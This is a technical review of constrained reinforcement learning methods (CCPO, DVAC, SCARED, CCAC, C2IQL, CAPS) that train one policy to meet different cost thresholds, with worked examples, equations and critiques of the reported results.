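In a Lagrangian algorithm, the threshold d influences the policy only through the multiplier λ. If all thresholds share one multiplier, the best policy at a threshold of 20 is also the best policy at 60, so the network can ignore the threshold input without performing worse. To make the policy respond to d, the designer needs a separate multiplier for each threshold. The algorithm updates each multiplier using the cost of episodes run at its threshold, so it has no multiplier for a threshold of 30 until the agent runs episodes at 30.

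The data also contain only three values of d, whereas a robot's position and speed vary at every step. Training pushes the network toward the right actions at those three values but leaves its behavior between and beyond them undetermined. It also pushes the network only weakly to use d at all, because cautious and bold policies do much the same thing in most states. A network that ignores d therefore makes only a small average error, which errors in the critics can easily hide. Yao and colleagues conclude that three thresholds are too few for the actor to learn to distinguish them on robots with complex dynamics. The baselines' results on those robots varied widely even at the thresholds they had trained on.

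### Critics that work at any threshold

Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO) also collects data at only a few thresholds, but it trains the policy at many others. For that it needs critics that can predict reward and cost at thresholds where the agent has never operated. Yao and colleagues split each critic into two factors:

Q_r(s,a|d) = ψ_r(s,a) · z_r(d) and Q_c(s,a|d) = ψ_c(s,a) · z_c(d).

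Here ψ(s,a) is a vector of M features that describe the state and action, z(d) is a vector of M weights, and the dot is the sum of their products. The threshold affects a prediction only through z(d), which is the same for every state and action. The network therefore applies what it learns about the effect of d in common states to rare ones.

For their theory, Yao and colleagues also assume that each entry of z is a polynomial in d, plus some random error. If the polynomial is quadratic and the error is zero, three training thresholds determine z everywhere. For example, z(30) is then always

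0.375 z(20) + 0.75 z(40) − 0.125 z(60),

and every Q-value at d = 30 is the same mix of the values at 20, 40 and 60. If the cost critic predicts 18, 30 and 36 for some action at those thresholds, its prediction at 30 is 24.75. CCPO thus interpolates between predictions of reward and cost, and works out the actions afterwards.

The factored form comes from successor features, a technique for transferring what an agent has learned to a new reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, changing the reward changes only the weights, and the value of a fixed policy changes with them in a known way. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) applies this idea to changes in the cost function. When the cost function changes, the method updates a single weight matrix by supervised learning, which is much faster than retraining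 the network.

Changing the threshold, by contrast, alters the best policy but not the reward or the cost, so the factored form no longer follows mathematically. Yao and colleagues assume it, arguing that a large enough set of features should make it possible. Their polynomial assumption is harder to defend. The frontier for the robot with three options on each trip has corners at thresholds of 1 and 4, which a low-degree polynomial rounds off. Their bound on the cost violation at untrained thresholds depends on both assumptions.

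### A target distribution for each threshold

The policy step extends CVPO, an earlier single-threshold algorithm that treats reinforcement learning as an inference problem. CVPO assumes that the agent has succeeded and infers which actions the agent probably took. The probability of success grows exponentially with a trajectory's total reward. Training alternates between an E-step, which calculates an improved action distribution q, and an M-step, which fits the policy network to q.

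For a threshold d, the E-step of CCPO solves this problem:

maximize E_s Σ_a q(a|s,d) Q_r(s,a|d)

subject to E_s Σ_a q(a|s,d) Q_c(s,a|d) ≤ d and E_s KL(q(·|s,d) ‖ π_old(·|s,d)) ≤ ξ.

E_s is an average over states. The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from the current policy π_old, and the limit ξ keeps each update small, because the critics are reliable only near behavior that the agent has tried. The solution has a closed form:

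q*(a|s,d) = π_old(a|s,d) exp((Q_r(s,a|d) − λQ_c(s,a|d))/τ) / Z(s,d),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action's probability rises or falls according to its reward minus λ times its cost. The temperature τ controls how strongly. Both numbers come from minimizing

g(λ,τ) = λd + τξ + τ E_s[log E_{a∼π_old} exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/τ)]

over λ ≥ 0 and τ ≥ 0. This function is convex and has only two unknowns, however large the network is. Its slope with respect to λ is d minus the predicted cost of q, so the minimization raises λ for as long as the predicted cost exceeds the threshold. A Lagrangian algorithm adjusts its multiplier in the same direction, but it has to run episodes to find out what the policy costs.

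For example, suppose the robot's current policy picks waiting, the side street and the main road equally often, and τ is fixed at 2 for simplicity.

| Threshold d | λ | Waiting | Side street | Main road | Expected cost | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2.16 | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.24 | 4% | 45% | 51% | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0 | <1% | 12% | 88% | 3.6 | 9.5 |

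At d = 2.5, the target distribution randomizes between the two streets so that the expected cost exactly equals the threshold. No fixed λ could achieve this when the robot always took the highest-scoring option. The rewards are a little below the frontier because the target is still close to the old policy. Further rounds, each starting from the previous target, close the gap.

The M-step then trains one network on the targets for all n sampled thresholds d_1, ..., d_n at once:

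maximize over θ: E_s (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a q*(a|s,d_i) log π_θ(a|s,d_i),

with another KL limit at each threshold so that no update is too large. This is supervised learning. The network learns to give high probability to the actions that the targets favor, with d_i as an input.

CCPO can do this calculation for a threshold without running an episode at that threshold. To train at d = 30, it gets the critics from z(30), uses the network to produce the current policy's actions at 30 for any stored state, and puts 30 into the term λd. The designer can therefore sample as many thresholds as computation allows, spaced as closely as training requires.

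The same independence is also a weakness, because if the cost critic underestimates cost at d = 30, the calculated λ is too low as well, and there is no measured cost at that threshold to correct it. Data from d = 60 may also lack the states that a good policy at 70 would visit. The E-step constraint averages predicted future cost over states from all parts of an episode, whereas the formal constraint limits the cost from the start. States near the end have little cost ahead of them, so including them loosens the constraint somewhat.

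### CCPO against its baselines

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five Run and Circle tasks, with a rolling ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged Ant robot. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, 50 episodes per seed and the thirteen thresholds. The two appended-threshold baselines are described above. The two interpolated baselines mix policies trained with the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, each at a single threshold of 20, 40 or 60. Each cell shows reward, then violation.

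| Task | CCPO | Appended, SAC | Appended, DDPG | Interpolated, PPO | Interpolated, TRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball-Circle | 711, 0.59 | 774, 5.32 | 763, 2.81 | 638, 3.11 | 699, 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 406, 1.60 | 332, 12.18 | 449, 14.48 | 440, 9.09 | 461, 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 631, 0.32 | 694, 13.24 | 735, 19.62 | 393, 0.45 | 381, 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 459, 0.23 | 356, 8.66 | 245, 11.33 | 399, 9.46 | 462, 47.97 |
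| Ant-Run | 661, 3.13 | 616, 8.47 | 595, 23.69 | 636, 5.16 | 630, 0.22 |

CCPO had the lowest violation on four of the five tasks, usually by a large factor. The thresholds average 40, so on Drone-Circle the appended SAC baseline exceeded the threshold by about a third on average, and CCPO by less than 1%. CCPO's violations are not zero, but zero may be impossible for any method with an expected-cost constraint, because violation is computed for each episode as max(0, C − d). A policy with a cost of d + 5 in half its episodes and d − 5 in the other half meets the constraint exactly but has an average violation of 2.5.

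CCPO earned less reward than both appended-threshold baselines on Ball-Circle and Drone-Circle, and less than the DDPG version on Car-Circle. Most of those higher rewards came with much higher cost, so they are weak evidence of which method is better at a given cost. CCPO lost more clearly on Ant-Run, where the interpolated TRPO policies violated the threshold by 0.22, compared with 3.13 for CCPO, and earned only 5% less reward. By Yao and colleagues' criteria, which put safety ahead of reward, interpolated TRPO ranks first on that task.

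The published averages are also slightly inconsistent. On Drone-Run, CCPO's average violation is 0.23 over all thirteen thresholds and 0.33 over the ten at which it collected no data. These averages imply a total violation of about 3.3 over the ten thresholds, more than the 3.0 over all thirteen. The Ball-Circle and Drone-Circle averages have the same problem. The discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison with the baselines, but the second decimal place of CCPO's averages is not very reliable.

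### Interpolating between single-threshold policies

In the interpolated baselines, the weights depend on the two training thresholds d_1 and d_2 closest to the user's d:

π(·|d) = w_1 π(·|d_1) + w_2 π(·|d_2), with w_1 = (d_2 − d)/(d_2 − d_1) and w_2 = (d − d_1)/(d_2 − d_1).

Yao and colleagues took the idea from control theory, where the part of a control signal that keeps a system safe can be proportional to how conservative the designer wants to be. This holds if halving the signal halves its effect, as it roughly does for a ball or a car.

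Averaging two policies' actions does not average their effects on a drone, because a rotor's lift grows with the square of its speed. If one policy sets the speed to 1 and the other to 3, the lifts are 1 and 9 and their average is 5, but the average speed of 2 produces a lift of only 4. The drone sinks, which neither policy was meant to cause, and may reach a state that neither encountered in training. Averaging can also fail when the two policies solve the task in different ways, such as passing an obstacle on opposite sides.

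On Drone-Circle, the interpolated TRPO policies' reward fell to 292 at thresholds between and beyond the training ones. On Drone-Run, their reward held up, but their average violation at those thresholds was 60, while the thresholds themselves averaged 40. Yao and colleagues also list Ant-Run as a failure of interpolation, but their figures show only a modest loss of reward there and, for TRPO, almost no violations.

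### What each component contributes, and its price

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO without its factored critics and, separately, without its conditioned policy step to see which part matters. Each cell again shows reward, then violation.

| Task | Full CCPO | Without factored critics | Without conditioned policy step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball-Circle | 711, 0.59 | 675, 0.60 | 641, 1.44 |
| Car-Circle | 406, 1.60 | 370, 6.42 | 387, 1.66 |
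| Drone-Circle | 631, 0.32 | 426, 8.67 | 521, 2.36 |
| Drone-Run | 459, 0.23 | 418, 3.28 | 387, 0.81 |
| Ant-Run | 661, 3.13 | 429, 10.66 | 466, 3.51 |

Removing the factored critics at least tripled violations on every task except Ball-Circle. Removing the policy step mostly lowered reward, by 5% to 30%, with a smaller rise in violations. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the drop in reward to the training thresholds, which can't fully support learning an adjustable policy on the drone and Ant tasks.

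Even without its policy step, CCPO violated the thresholds less than the SAC baseline with the threshold d appended to its state on all five tasks. Some of that advantage may come from CCPO's base algorithm rather than from how it handles thresholds. CCPO builds on CVPO, while the baselines build on Lagrangian algorithms, which tend to overshoot, and the main comparison doesn't include CVPO with d appended to the state.

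Yao and colleagues concede that CCPO takes more computation than Lagrangian methods, because every E-step solves a convex problem. The number of problems per update grows with the number of sampled thresholds, and each problem needs sampled actions and critic predictions over a batch of states.

### Sampling multipliers during training

A group at Seoul National University reached an adjustable policy from the other side of the Lagrangian. Lee, Heo and colleagues, in *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy λ as its input, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do, and leave d out of training altogether. Their method, DVAC, extends SAC. It draws a random λ for each training episode and runs π(a|s,λ). The critics and the policy then train on the combined reward

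(r − λc)/(1 + λ).

The division keeps the reward on a similar scale when λ is large. DVAC stores r and c separately, so it can reuse each recorded step with newly drawn values of λ. Because λ stays constant within an episode, the Bellman operator for a fixed policy is a contraction for all λ at once. Lee and colleagues prove that training converges when the number of actions is finite. BFTQ, whose budget changes as part of the action, has no such general guarantee.

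After training, a binary search uses a separate cost critic Q_c(s,a,λ) to convert the user's threshold d into a multiplier λ. This works because the expected cost of the best policy never rises as λ increases. If d = 25 and the critic predicts a cost of 15 at λ = 2, the search tries λ = 1. If the predicted cost there is 32, it tries λ = 1.5. (Lee and colleagues write at one point that a smaller λ lowers the cost, which contradicts their proof.) SAC rewards some randomness, so the policy's actions change gradually with λ instead of jumping at certain multipliers, and the search can get closer to d.

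In DVAC, the search can evaluate the critic at states from stored training data or from the agent's most recent steps. With recent steps, λ can adapt while the agent operates, and a moving average smooths its changes. Unlike in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' run-time update, λ responds to predicted cost, so the agent doesn't have to exceed its budget before it becomes more cautious. To make the cost critic less likely to underestimate cost, Lee and colleagues add a loss term that raises its predictions for actions outside the stored data.

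DVAC was tested on four navigation tasks, in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons without entering hazards. With λ from the search over stored data, the average cost was between 63% and 100% of the threshold on all four tasks, so the policy used most of its allowance. Sweeping λ on three of the tasks gave a reward-cost frontier as safe as those of single-threshold baselines. On PointButton, where it is hard to finish the task at low cost, the frontier was worse than the baselines'.

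In another test, the robot trained among eight hazards and then faced four or twelve.

| Source of states for the search | Reward, 4 hazards | Cost, 4 hazards | Reward, 12 hazards | Cost, 12 hazards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored data | 24.2 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| Recent steps | 25.8 | 17.2 | 11.1 | 33.2 |

Using recent steps made the robot bolder among few hazards and more careful among many, as it should be. The correction was small, though, with the cost falling by only 9% in the crowded version.

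Lee and colleagues also moved policies from simulation to a real wheeled robot without further training. On the robot, DVAC had an average cost of 3.7, compared with 17.6 to 27.6 for three single-threshold methods, and its reward of 25.0 was within their range of 22.8 to 27.4. But in the crowded simulation, its cost of 68.4 was close to the best baseline's 69.8, and its reward was the lowest of the four methods.

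The designer has to choose the range of λ before training, and a good range can differ a lot between tasks. When Kwon and colleagues tuned A-Lag, the largest multiplier that kept the final return above 75% of its unadjusted level was 1 in a dark room and 30 for a four-legged robot. A-Lag applies λ to the predicted cost of the next step, so these values don't transfer to DVAC, but they illustrate how much the range can vary. Random multipliers also make training less safe. Lee and colleagues note that DVAC often runs unsafe policies even late in training, because it keeps drawing low values of λ to collect data.

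Lee and colleagues call DVAC the first method to use a single policy of this kind to adapt to different thresholds or environments after training, and Yao and colleagues call CCPO the first successful online method to meet unseen thresholds safely. However, BFTQ had already gathered its own data and handled a range of budgets in 2019, and Sauté RL ran at new thresholds in 2022, though with some violations.

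### A penalty that starts at the threshold

SCARED, the in-context agent to which Q-Barrier adds a filter, is a more recent online method. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) trains it on many tasks at once, with the remaining budget as an input. The aim is to maximize total return over K test episodes on a new task while keeping each episode's expected cost at or below d.

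A standard Lagrangian for this problem has K multipliers, one for each episode. The designer then has to fix K before training, and the multipliers for later episodes update less often if some training runs are short, which makes learning unstable. One shared multiplier avoids this but creates a different problem, since it goes on penalizing cost in episodes that are already within the limit. Moeini and colleagues therefore penalize only the excess:

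maximize Σ_k J_r,k(π) − λ Σ_k max(0, J_c,k(π) − d),

where J_r,k and J_c,k are the expected reward and cost of episode k. They update λ with the largest excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + η max_k (J_c,k(π) − d)).

Suppose d = 20 and three episodes have expected costs of 40, 25 and 10. The penalty includes the excesses of 20 and 5 but leaves out the third episode, so its low cost can't offset the first two. The multiplier rises by 20η.

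This change also removes the problem with the appended-threshold baselines. The penalty now begins at the threshold d, so the best policy depends on d even if λ is the same for every threshold. For the robot's trips with λ = 10, the best policy at d = 2.5 is the equal mix of the two streets, with a reward of 8. At d = 0.5 it is the equal mix of the side street and waiting, with a reward of 3. Both match the frontier. λ only has to exceed the frontier's steepest slope, which is 6 in this example. With λ = 4, below that slope, and d = 0.5, the robot would always take the side street and incur the penalty.

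Moeini and colleagues prove the general version. If the duality gap is zero and λ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier, the fixed points of their updates are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. The proof concerns ideal policies and doesn't show that training reaches such a point. The implementation uses learned critics to estimate the expected reward and cost.

Moeini and colleagues ran experiments with hidden obstacles and goals, and with running robots whose target speeds vary. In the grid version, 25 obstacles lie in a 9 × 9 map, and the agent learns where they are only by stepping on them. Obstacles and goals are mostly near the center during training and mostly near the edges during testing. The team drew 100 budgets per environment, from 1 to 10 in the grid, from 10 to 50 in the continuous navigation tasks and from 0 to 5 for the running robots. Total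 return rose with the budget in every environment. The highest episode cost followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it.

None of the baselines responded consistently to the budget. A transformer that imitated the logs of a Lagrangian algorithm earned less reward in the grid as its budget grew, and two meta-learning methods, which update their weights during testing, behaved the same at every budget. These are weak baselines for judging adjustability, and the comparison includes neither CCPO nor DVAC. SCARED also trained with many different budgets, so the results show adaptation to new tasks more than to new thresholds.

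Like the other two methods, SCARED learned in simulators, where an unsafe action harms nobody. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites CCPO as its example of an adjustable policy trained online. The two methods it lists with CCPO learn from recorded data.

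## Learning adjustable policies from fixed data

CCPO predicts costs at thresholds where the agent has never operated, but it still runs episodes at a few thresholds, which correct some of its errors. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset gets no such corrections before deployment. But a dataset produced by many drivers or algorithms contains both cautious and reckless behavior and records the cost of each trajectory, so the designer can use those costs to train one policy for many budgets.

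### Recorded costs as budgets

A trajectory with a total cost of 12 is an example of how to act with a budget of 12. Guo and colleagues therefore label each recorded trajectory with an initial budget b equal to its total cost, then subtract each cost as it occurs. In this example, the label falls from 12 to 11 after a step with a cost of 1, and it is 0 at the end. The label at any step is the cost-to-go, the total cost from that step to the end.

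Most offline methods need the cost limit before training starts. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021), for example, treats it as a known constant. If the data have budget labels, a policy can be trained on the range of limits in the dataset, and the user chooses one after training.

This approach only works if the data are varied. *SaFormer*, which also uses recorded costs as an input, assumes that trajectories differ in total cost and that reward and cost are at least weakly correlated. If no trajectory incurred any cost, every cost label would be 0 and the method would amount to ordinary imitation learning.

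Even varied data may contain little safe behavior. Guo and colleagues tested nine DSRL tasks with budgets of 5 or 10. In eight of the nine datasets, fewer than 10% of the trajectories were within the budget. Imitating only those safe trajectories produced policies that exceeded the budget on five of the nine tasks. (The opposite shortage also occurs. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, work with records that contain few violations, which makes it hard for a cost critic to learn where the danger begins.)

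Critics can get more out of scarce data than imitation can. Suppose one trajectory is safe only in its first half, another is safe only in its second half, and both pass through the same state in the middle. No recorded trajectory is safe throughout, but the Bellman update can join the two safe halves, which researchers call stitching.

### Over-budget actions in CCAC

Guo and colleagues' constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC) gives the policy and both critics the remaining budget b as an extra input. Its main idea is to find state-action pairs that would exceed the budget and raise their predicted cost.

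In CCAC, Guo and colleagues call a state-action pair (s,a) "out-of-distribution" for a budget b if taking action a in state s would lead to a total cost above b. The term normally means that something is absent from the training data, but here a pair that appears a thousand times in the data can be out-of-distribution at a budget of 5 and in-distribution at 40, so "over budget" is a clearer name.

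The dataset contains some over-budget state-action pairs, but Guo and colleagues found too few to train on, so they generate more with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a state, an action and a budget into a short random code, and its decoder reconstructs the state and action from the code and the budget. Training minimizes the reconstruction error and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The trained decoder can then turn a random code and a budget into a new, plausible pair. Earlier offline methods used similar generators for actions only, but CCAC also generates states because the agent will meet unfamiliar ones.

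A classifier then decides which generated pairs are over budget. To train it, the algorithm compares each recorded pair's label b, the cost still to come, with a budget b̄ drawn from the data. The pair counts as within budget if b ≤ b̄ and as over budget otherwise. The classifier also trains on the autoencoder's reconstructions of recorded pairs, which keep the original labels. This assumes that similar actions in similar states lead to similar costs.

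The labels are based on observed outcomes, which is a problem when those outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of a cost of 50 and otherwise costs nothing. Nine in ten runs through the shortcut are labeled 0, so a well-trained classifier estimates a 10% chance that the shortcut is over budget, even for a budget of 0. CCAC only treats a pair as over budget if this estimate exceeds 50%, so it treats the shortcut as within budget, although the expected cost is 5. The cost critic has the same problem, because the transitions labeled 0 are the lucky ones. The robots in Guo and colleagues' experiments move in simulated physics with little randomness, so those tests would not reveal the problem.

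### The cost critic and its theorem

The cost critic minimizes the usual Bellman error on recorded data, with one constraint:

E_{(s,a)∼ν}[Q_c(s,a|b)] ≥ m.

Here ν is the distribution of generated pairs that the classifier marks as over budget, and m is a floor that the designer sets. A multiplier λ_c enforces the constraint. Minimizing the Bellman error keeps predictions for recorded pairs near their actual costs, while the constraint raises predictions for over-budget pairs.

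Guo and colleagues suggest setting m above the largest budget in the data, so that over-budget pairs appear to exceed any budget. But they list a constraint threshold of 5 for every task. If that threshold is m, it would not rule out a pair at a budget of 10.

Their theorem gives the critic's value after the updates converge:

Q̂_c = Q_c + (λ_c/2) (I − γP^π)⁻¹ (ν/d_D).

Q_c is the true expected cost, P^π gives the probabilities of moving from one pair to the next under the policy, and d_D is how often the data contain each pair at that budget. Each update adds λ_c/2 times the ratio ν/d_D, and the inverse matrix sums these additions over all future steps. If λ_c = 4 and the generator produces a pair half as often as the data contain it, each visit to that pair adds 1 to the predicted cost. A policy that visits such a pair at every step accumulates 100 at γ = 0.99. Since no term is negative,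 the critic never underestimates cost, and a large enough λ_c raises the predicted cost of every over-budget pair above m.

The theorem assumes that every generated pair has a positive probability in the data, so it doesn't cover pairs that are missing from the data. Those are what "out-of-distribution" usually means, and they are the usual danger in offline learning. The theorem also assumes exact updates with no network error, and it concerns the critic's values, so it doesn't prove that the resulting policy is safe. The matrix spreads the increase backwards, which raises the predicted cost of any safe pair that may lead to over-budget pairs. Guo and colleagues accept this because they found it made the policy only mildly conservative.

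The reward critic minimizes the ordinary Bellman error. Offline methods usually lower the predicted reward of unfamiliar actions, but Guo and colleagues argue that raising the predicted cost of those actions has the same effect on the policy. They tested this on five tasks by replacing the reward critic with one that learns only from recorded actions. The average reward fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and the average cost fell from 0.47 to 0.43 of the budget.

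The policy maximizes Q_r(s,a|b) while keeping the average of Q_c(s,a|b) at or below b, for every b in the data. A small network outputs a separate multiplier for each budget, which pushes the policy to respond to b. The autoencoder and classifier train first, because a poor classifier early on would corrupt the cost critic.

### How well CCAC adapts

Guo and colleagues compared CCAC with ten other methods on Run, Circle and Velocity tasks. In the Velocity tasks, robots run forward under a speed limit. The budget was 5 for Run and Circle and 10 for Velocity. They then removed every trajectory that cost less than twice the test budget and trained again. The table compares CCAC with four of the baselines. Rewards are scaled so that 1 matches the best recorded trajectory within the budget, and costs are divided by the budget.

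| Method | All data: reward | All data: cost | Safe data removed: reward | Safe data removed: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCAC | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model | 0.90 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 2.41 |
| TREBI, which plans whole trajectories | 0.60 | 3.42 | 0.51 | 2.41 |
| Sauté RL with a pessimistic offline critic | 0.55 | 2.29 | 0.45 | 4.91 |
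| FISOR, which allows no violations | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

CCAC's average cost was within the budget on all nine tasks in both experiments. It earned about the same reward as CDT at a much lower cost, and much more reward than FISOR at a similar cost.

These are averages, and single episodes can be much worse. On Car-Circle, the mean cost was 0.73 of the budget with a standard deviation of 1.95, so at least one episode must have had a cost more than 2.6 times the budget. CCAC also often used less than the full budget. On Ball-Circle, its average cost was zero, with a reward of 0.87.

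Guo and colleagues call the budgets in the second experiment unseen, but they were unseen only as starting budgets. The labels on a trajectory with a total cost of 12 fall from 12 to 0, so the network still trained on a budget of 5, though mostly in later states. Learning to start with a budget of 5 from such data still requires stitching, and CCAC did this better than the baselines. It also kept costs below the budget at other untrained starting values, from 3 to 9 on Run and Circle and from 3 to 18 on Velocity.

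Raising the budget during an episode is a harder test, since labels in the data only fall. When Guo and colleagues doubled the budget halfway through, CCAC adjusted without exceeding it, while the other adjustable methods either violated the limit or lost a lot of reward.

When CCAC was trained on a quarter of the trajectories from the six Run and Circle tasks, its average reward fell from 0.91 to 0.84 and its average cost rose from 0.30 to 0.66. Guo and colleagues write that it still satisfied the constraints, but on Car-Circle its cost was 1.1 times the budget.

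In Guo and colleagues' ablation, removing the generator and classifier raised costs substantially and lowered rewards moderately. Raising the cost critic's estimates only on recorded over-budget state-action pairs helped little, and adding those pairs to the generated ones changed almost nothing. They expect the generator to become a bottleneck when states and actions have many dimensions. Their nine tasks include none of DSRL's driving tasks or its tasks with goals, buttons or boxes, so the experiments don't show how many dimensions that takes.

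### Learning values without unseen actions

Another way to handle actions missing from the data is never to evaluate them. Ordinary Q-learning values a state by the action with the highest estimated value, which is often one that is absent from the data and that the critic has overestimated. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids this by estimating an upper expectile of the values of recorded actions.

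An expectile is like an average that weights errors on one side more heavily. Suppose the data contain three actions in a state, with values of 2, 4 and 10. Their mean is 5.3. If errors from estimating too low count nine times as much as errors from estimating too high, the expectile is 8.7. As this weighting increases, the expectile approaches 10, the value of the best recorded action. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a state value V(s) as an expectile and then uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q(s,a), so training never uses the value of an unseen action.

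IQL's value function corresponds to an implicit policy that favors the better recorded actions. IQL then trains an explicit policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose value is well above V(s). *AlignIQL* (2024) points out that this explicit policy is not guaranteed to be the one whose value the function estimates.

The cost critic needs to evaluate the same policy as the reward critic. Suppose the data contain a fast action with a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, and a slow action with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. If the cost critic used its own expectile, weighted toward low costs, it would predict a cost near 1, while the reward-seeking policy would take the fast action and incur a cost of 8. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) addresses this mismatch with constrained implicit Q-learning (CIQL), which extends the implicit update to problems with constraints and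 estimates cost under the same implicit policy as reward.

C2IQL extends CIQL with a constraint input, which lets one trained policy serve different thresholds, and a model that converts discounted cost predictions into undiscounted totals. CCAC doesn't make this conversion, although its critics predict discounted costs and its budgets are undiscounted.

The conversion is not one-to-one, because the same discounted cost can come from very different totals. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a discounted cost of 10 could mean:

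- about 10 unsafe steps in a row, starting now;
- about 32 in a row, starting 100 steps from now;
- about 137 in a row, starting 200 steps from now.

With a budget of 25, only the future with a total cost of 10 is acceptable. If a model were given only the discounted cost, and totals of 10 and 32 were equally common in the data, it would minimize squared error by predicting 21 and would wrongly accept both futures. To do better, it needs information about when the costs will occur. The state may provide this, since a car's position on its route suggests how far away the next hazard is. A prediction at another discount factor would also help, because at γ = 0.999 the discounted costs of the two futures are about 10 and 28. Even then, the model learns about timing from the behavior in the dataset, and the new policy may incur its costs earlier or later.

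Liu, Li and Zhang report that C2IQL earned higher rewards than the baselines on DSRL while satisfying the constraints at different thresholds. They attribute part of the improvement to the conversion, because they found that inaccurate discounted approximations of the constraint limited CIQL's performance.

### Switching between policies

CAPS, from *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024), trains several policies with different tradeoffs between reward and cost. It uses the threshold only to choose among them at each step, not as an input to the policies.

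Training runs an ordinary offline algorithm in full twice, once to maximize reward and once to minimize cost. Each run produces a policy and a critic, Q_r for reward or Q_c for cost. The designer can extract more policies from Q_r − λ_k Q_c for a few fixed multipliers λ_k, which takes much less computation than a full run. All the policies share one network body and differ only in their output layers, or heads.

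At each step, every head proposes an action, and CAPS does the following:

1. Keep the actions with Q_c(s,a) ≤ b, where b is the threshold d minus the cost so far.
2. Among those, take the action with the highest Q_r(s,a).
3. If no action passes the first step, take the one with the lowest Q_c(s,a).

Suppose there are two heads. The reward head proposes an action with Q_r = 20 and Q_c = 5, and the cost head proposes one with Q_r = 12 and Q_c = 1. With b = 8, both actions have a Q_c within b, and CAPS takes the reward head's action. With b = 3, only the cost head's action does. With b = 0.5, neither does, and CAPS takes the cost head's action because it has the lower Q_c.

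Q_c comes from the run that minimizes cost, so it predicts the cost of taking an action once and then acting as cautiously as possible. The filter uses it to check whether the agent can still stay within the budget after this action. The agent's actual cost may be higher than predicted, because CAPS may pick the reward head again at the next step.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound for this rule. Let V_c(s) be the minimum attainable cost from state s, and let T − t be the number of steps left. The expected future cost is then at most

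max(V_c(s), b) + (T − t)v.

The number v is the largest possible difference in minimum attainable cost between two states that the same action might lead to, so it measures how much chance can affect cost. The bound assumes that Q_c is exact and that the cost-minimizing policy is among the candidate policies. It holds for any Q_r, so errors in predicted reward don't weaken it.

In a deterministic environment, v is zero and the agent stays within the budget whenever possible. The guarantee weakens quickly with randomness. At v = 0.1 with 1,000 steps remaining, the bound is 100 above the budget, which is too loose to be useful for a threshold of 20.

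Randomness can push an agent's expected cost above its limit even when its actions pass the filter. Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 can take an action that has a 1% chance of leading to a state where it can't avoid a cost of 1,000, and otherwise has no cost. The action's expected cost is 10, so it passes the filter. In the 99% of cases where nothing goes wrong, the agent still has its whole budget and can incur a further cost of 10. The total expected cost is therefore 10 + 9.9 = 19.9, almost twice the limit. This happens because CAPS subtracts the costs that occurred from the budget, but not the expected cost of risks that the agent took without consequence.

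The shared network body also conflicts with the assumption that one head minimizes cost. In one navigation task, Chemingui and colleagues found that the cost head had a reward of about −0.1 and a cost near 0 when the heads were trained separately with an algorithm called SAC+BC. When the heads shared a body, its reward rose to about 0.33 and its cost to about 20. Sharing improved CAPS's overall results, but a cost head with a cost of about 20 is a poor fallback for a threshold of 10.

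### CAPS on 38 tasks

Chemingui and colleagues tested two versions of CAPS with two heads, one built on IQL and the other on SAC+BC, on all 38 DSRL tasks. With cost averaged over three thresholds, the IQL version stayed within the limit on 34 tasks and the SAC+BC version on 30. CDT did so on 18 tasks according to the paper's table, or 19 according to its text. Constraints-penalized Q-learning, which trained a new policy for each threshold, stayed within the limit on 20 tasks in the same table, but earned almost no reward on many of them.

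Averages over thresholds can hide violations at strict limits, but Chemingui and colleagues also counted the safe tasks at each limit. The SafetyGymnasium tasks always had twice the limit of the other tasks.

| Limit (SafetyGymnasium limit) | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (10) | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 (20) | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 (30) | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 (40) | 33 | 32 | 20 |
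| 30 (60) | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 (80) | 33 | 35 | 25 |

Both versions stayed within the limit on more tasks than CDT at every setting, but at the strictest limits they still exceeded it on more than half the tasks. The added safety also reduced reward. On the SafetyGymnasium tasks, the IQL version had an average reward of 0.36 and a normalized cost of 0.72, compared with 0.54 and 1.66 for CDT.

CAPS performed better with four heads than with two, but going to eight added little. Chemingui and colleagues still prefer two heads because the designer then doesn't have to choose any multipliers λ_k.

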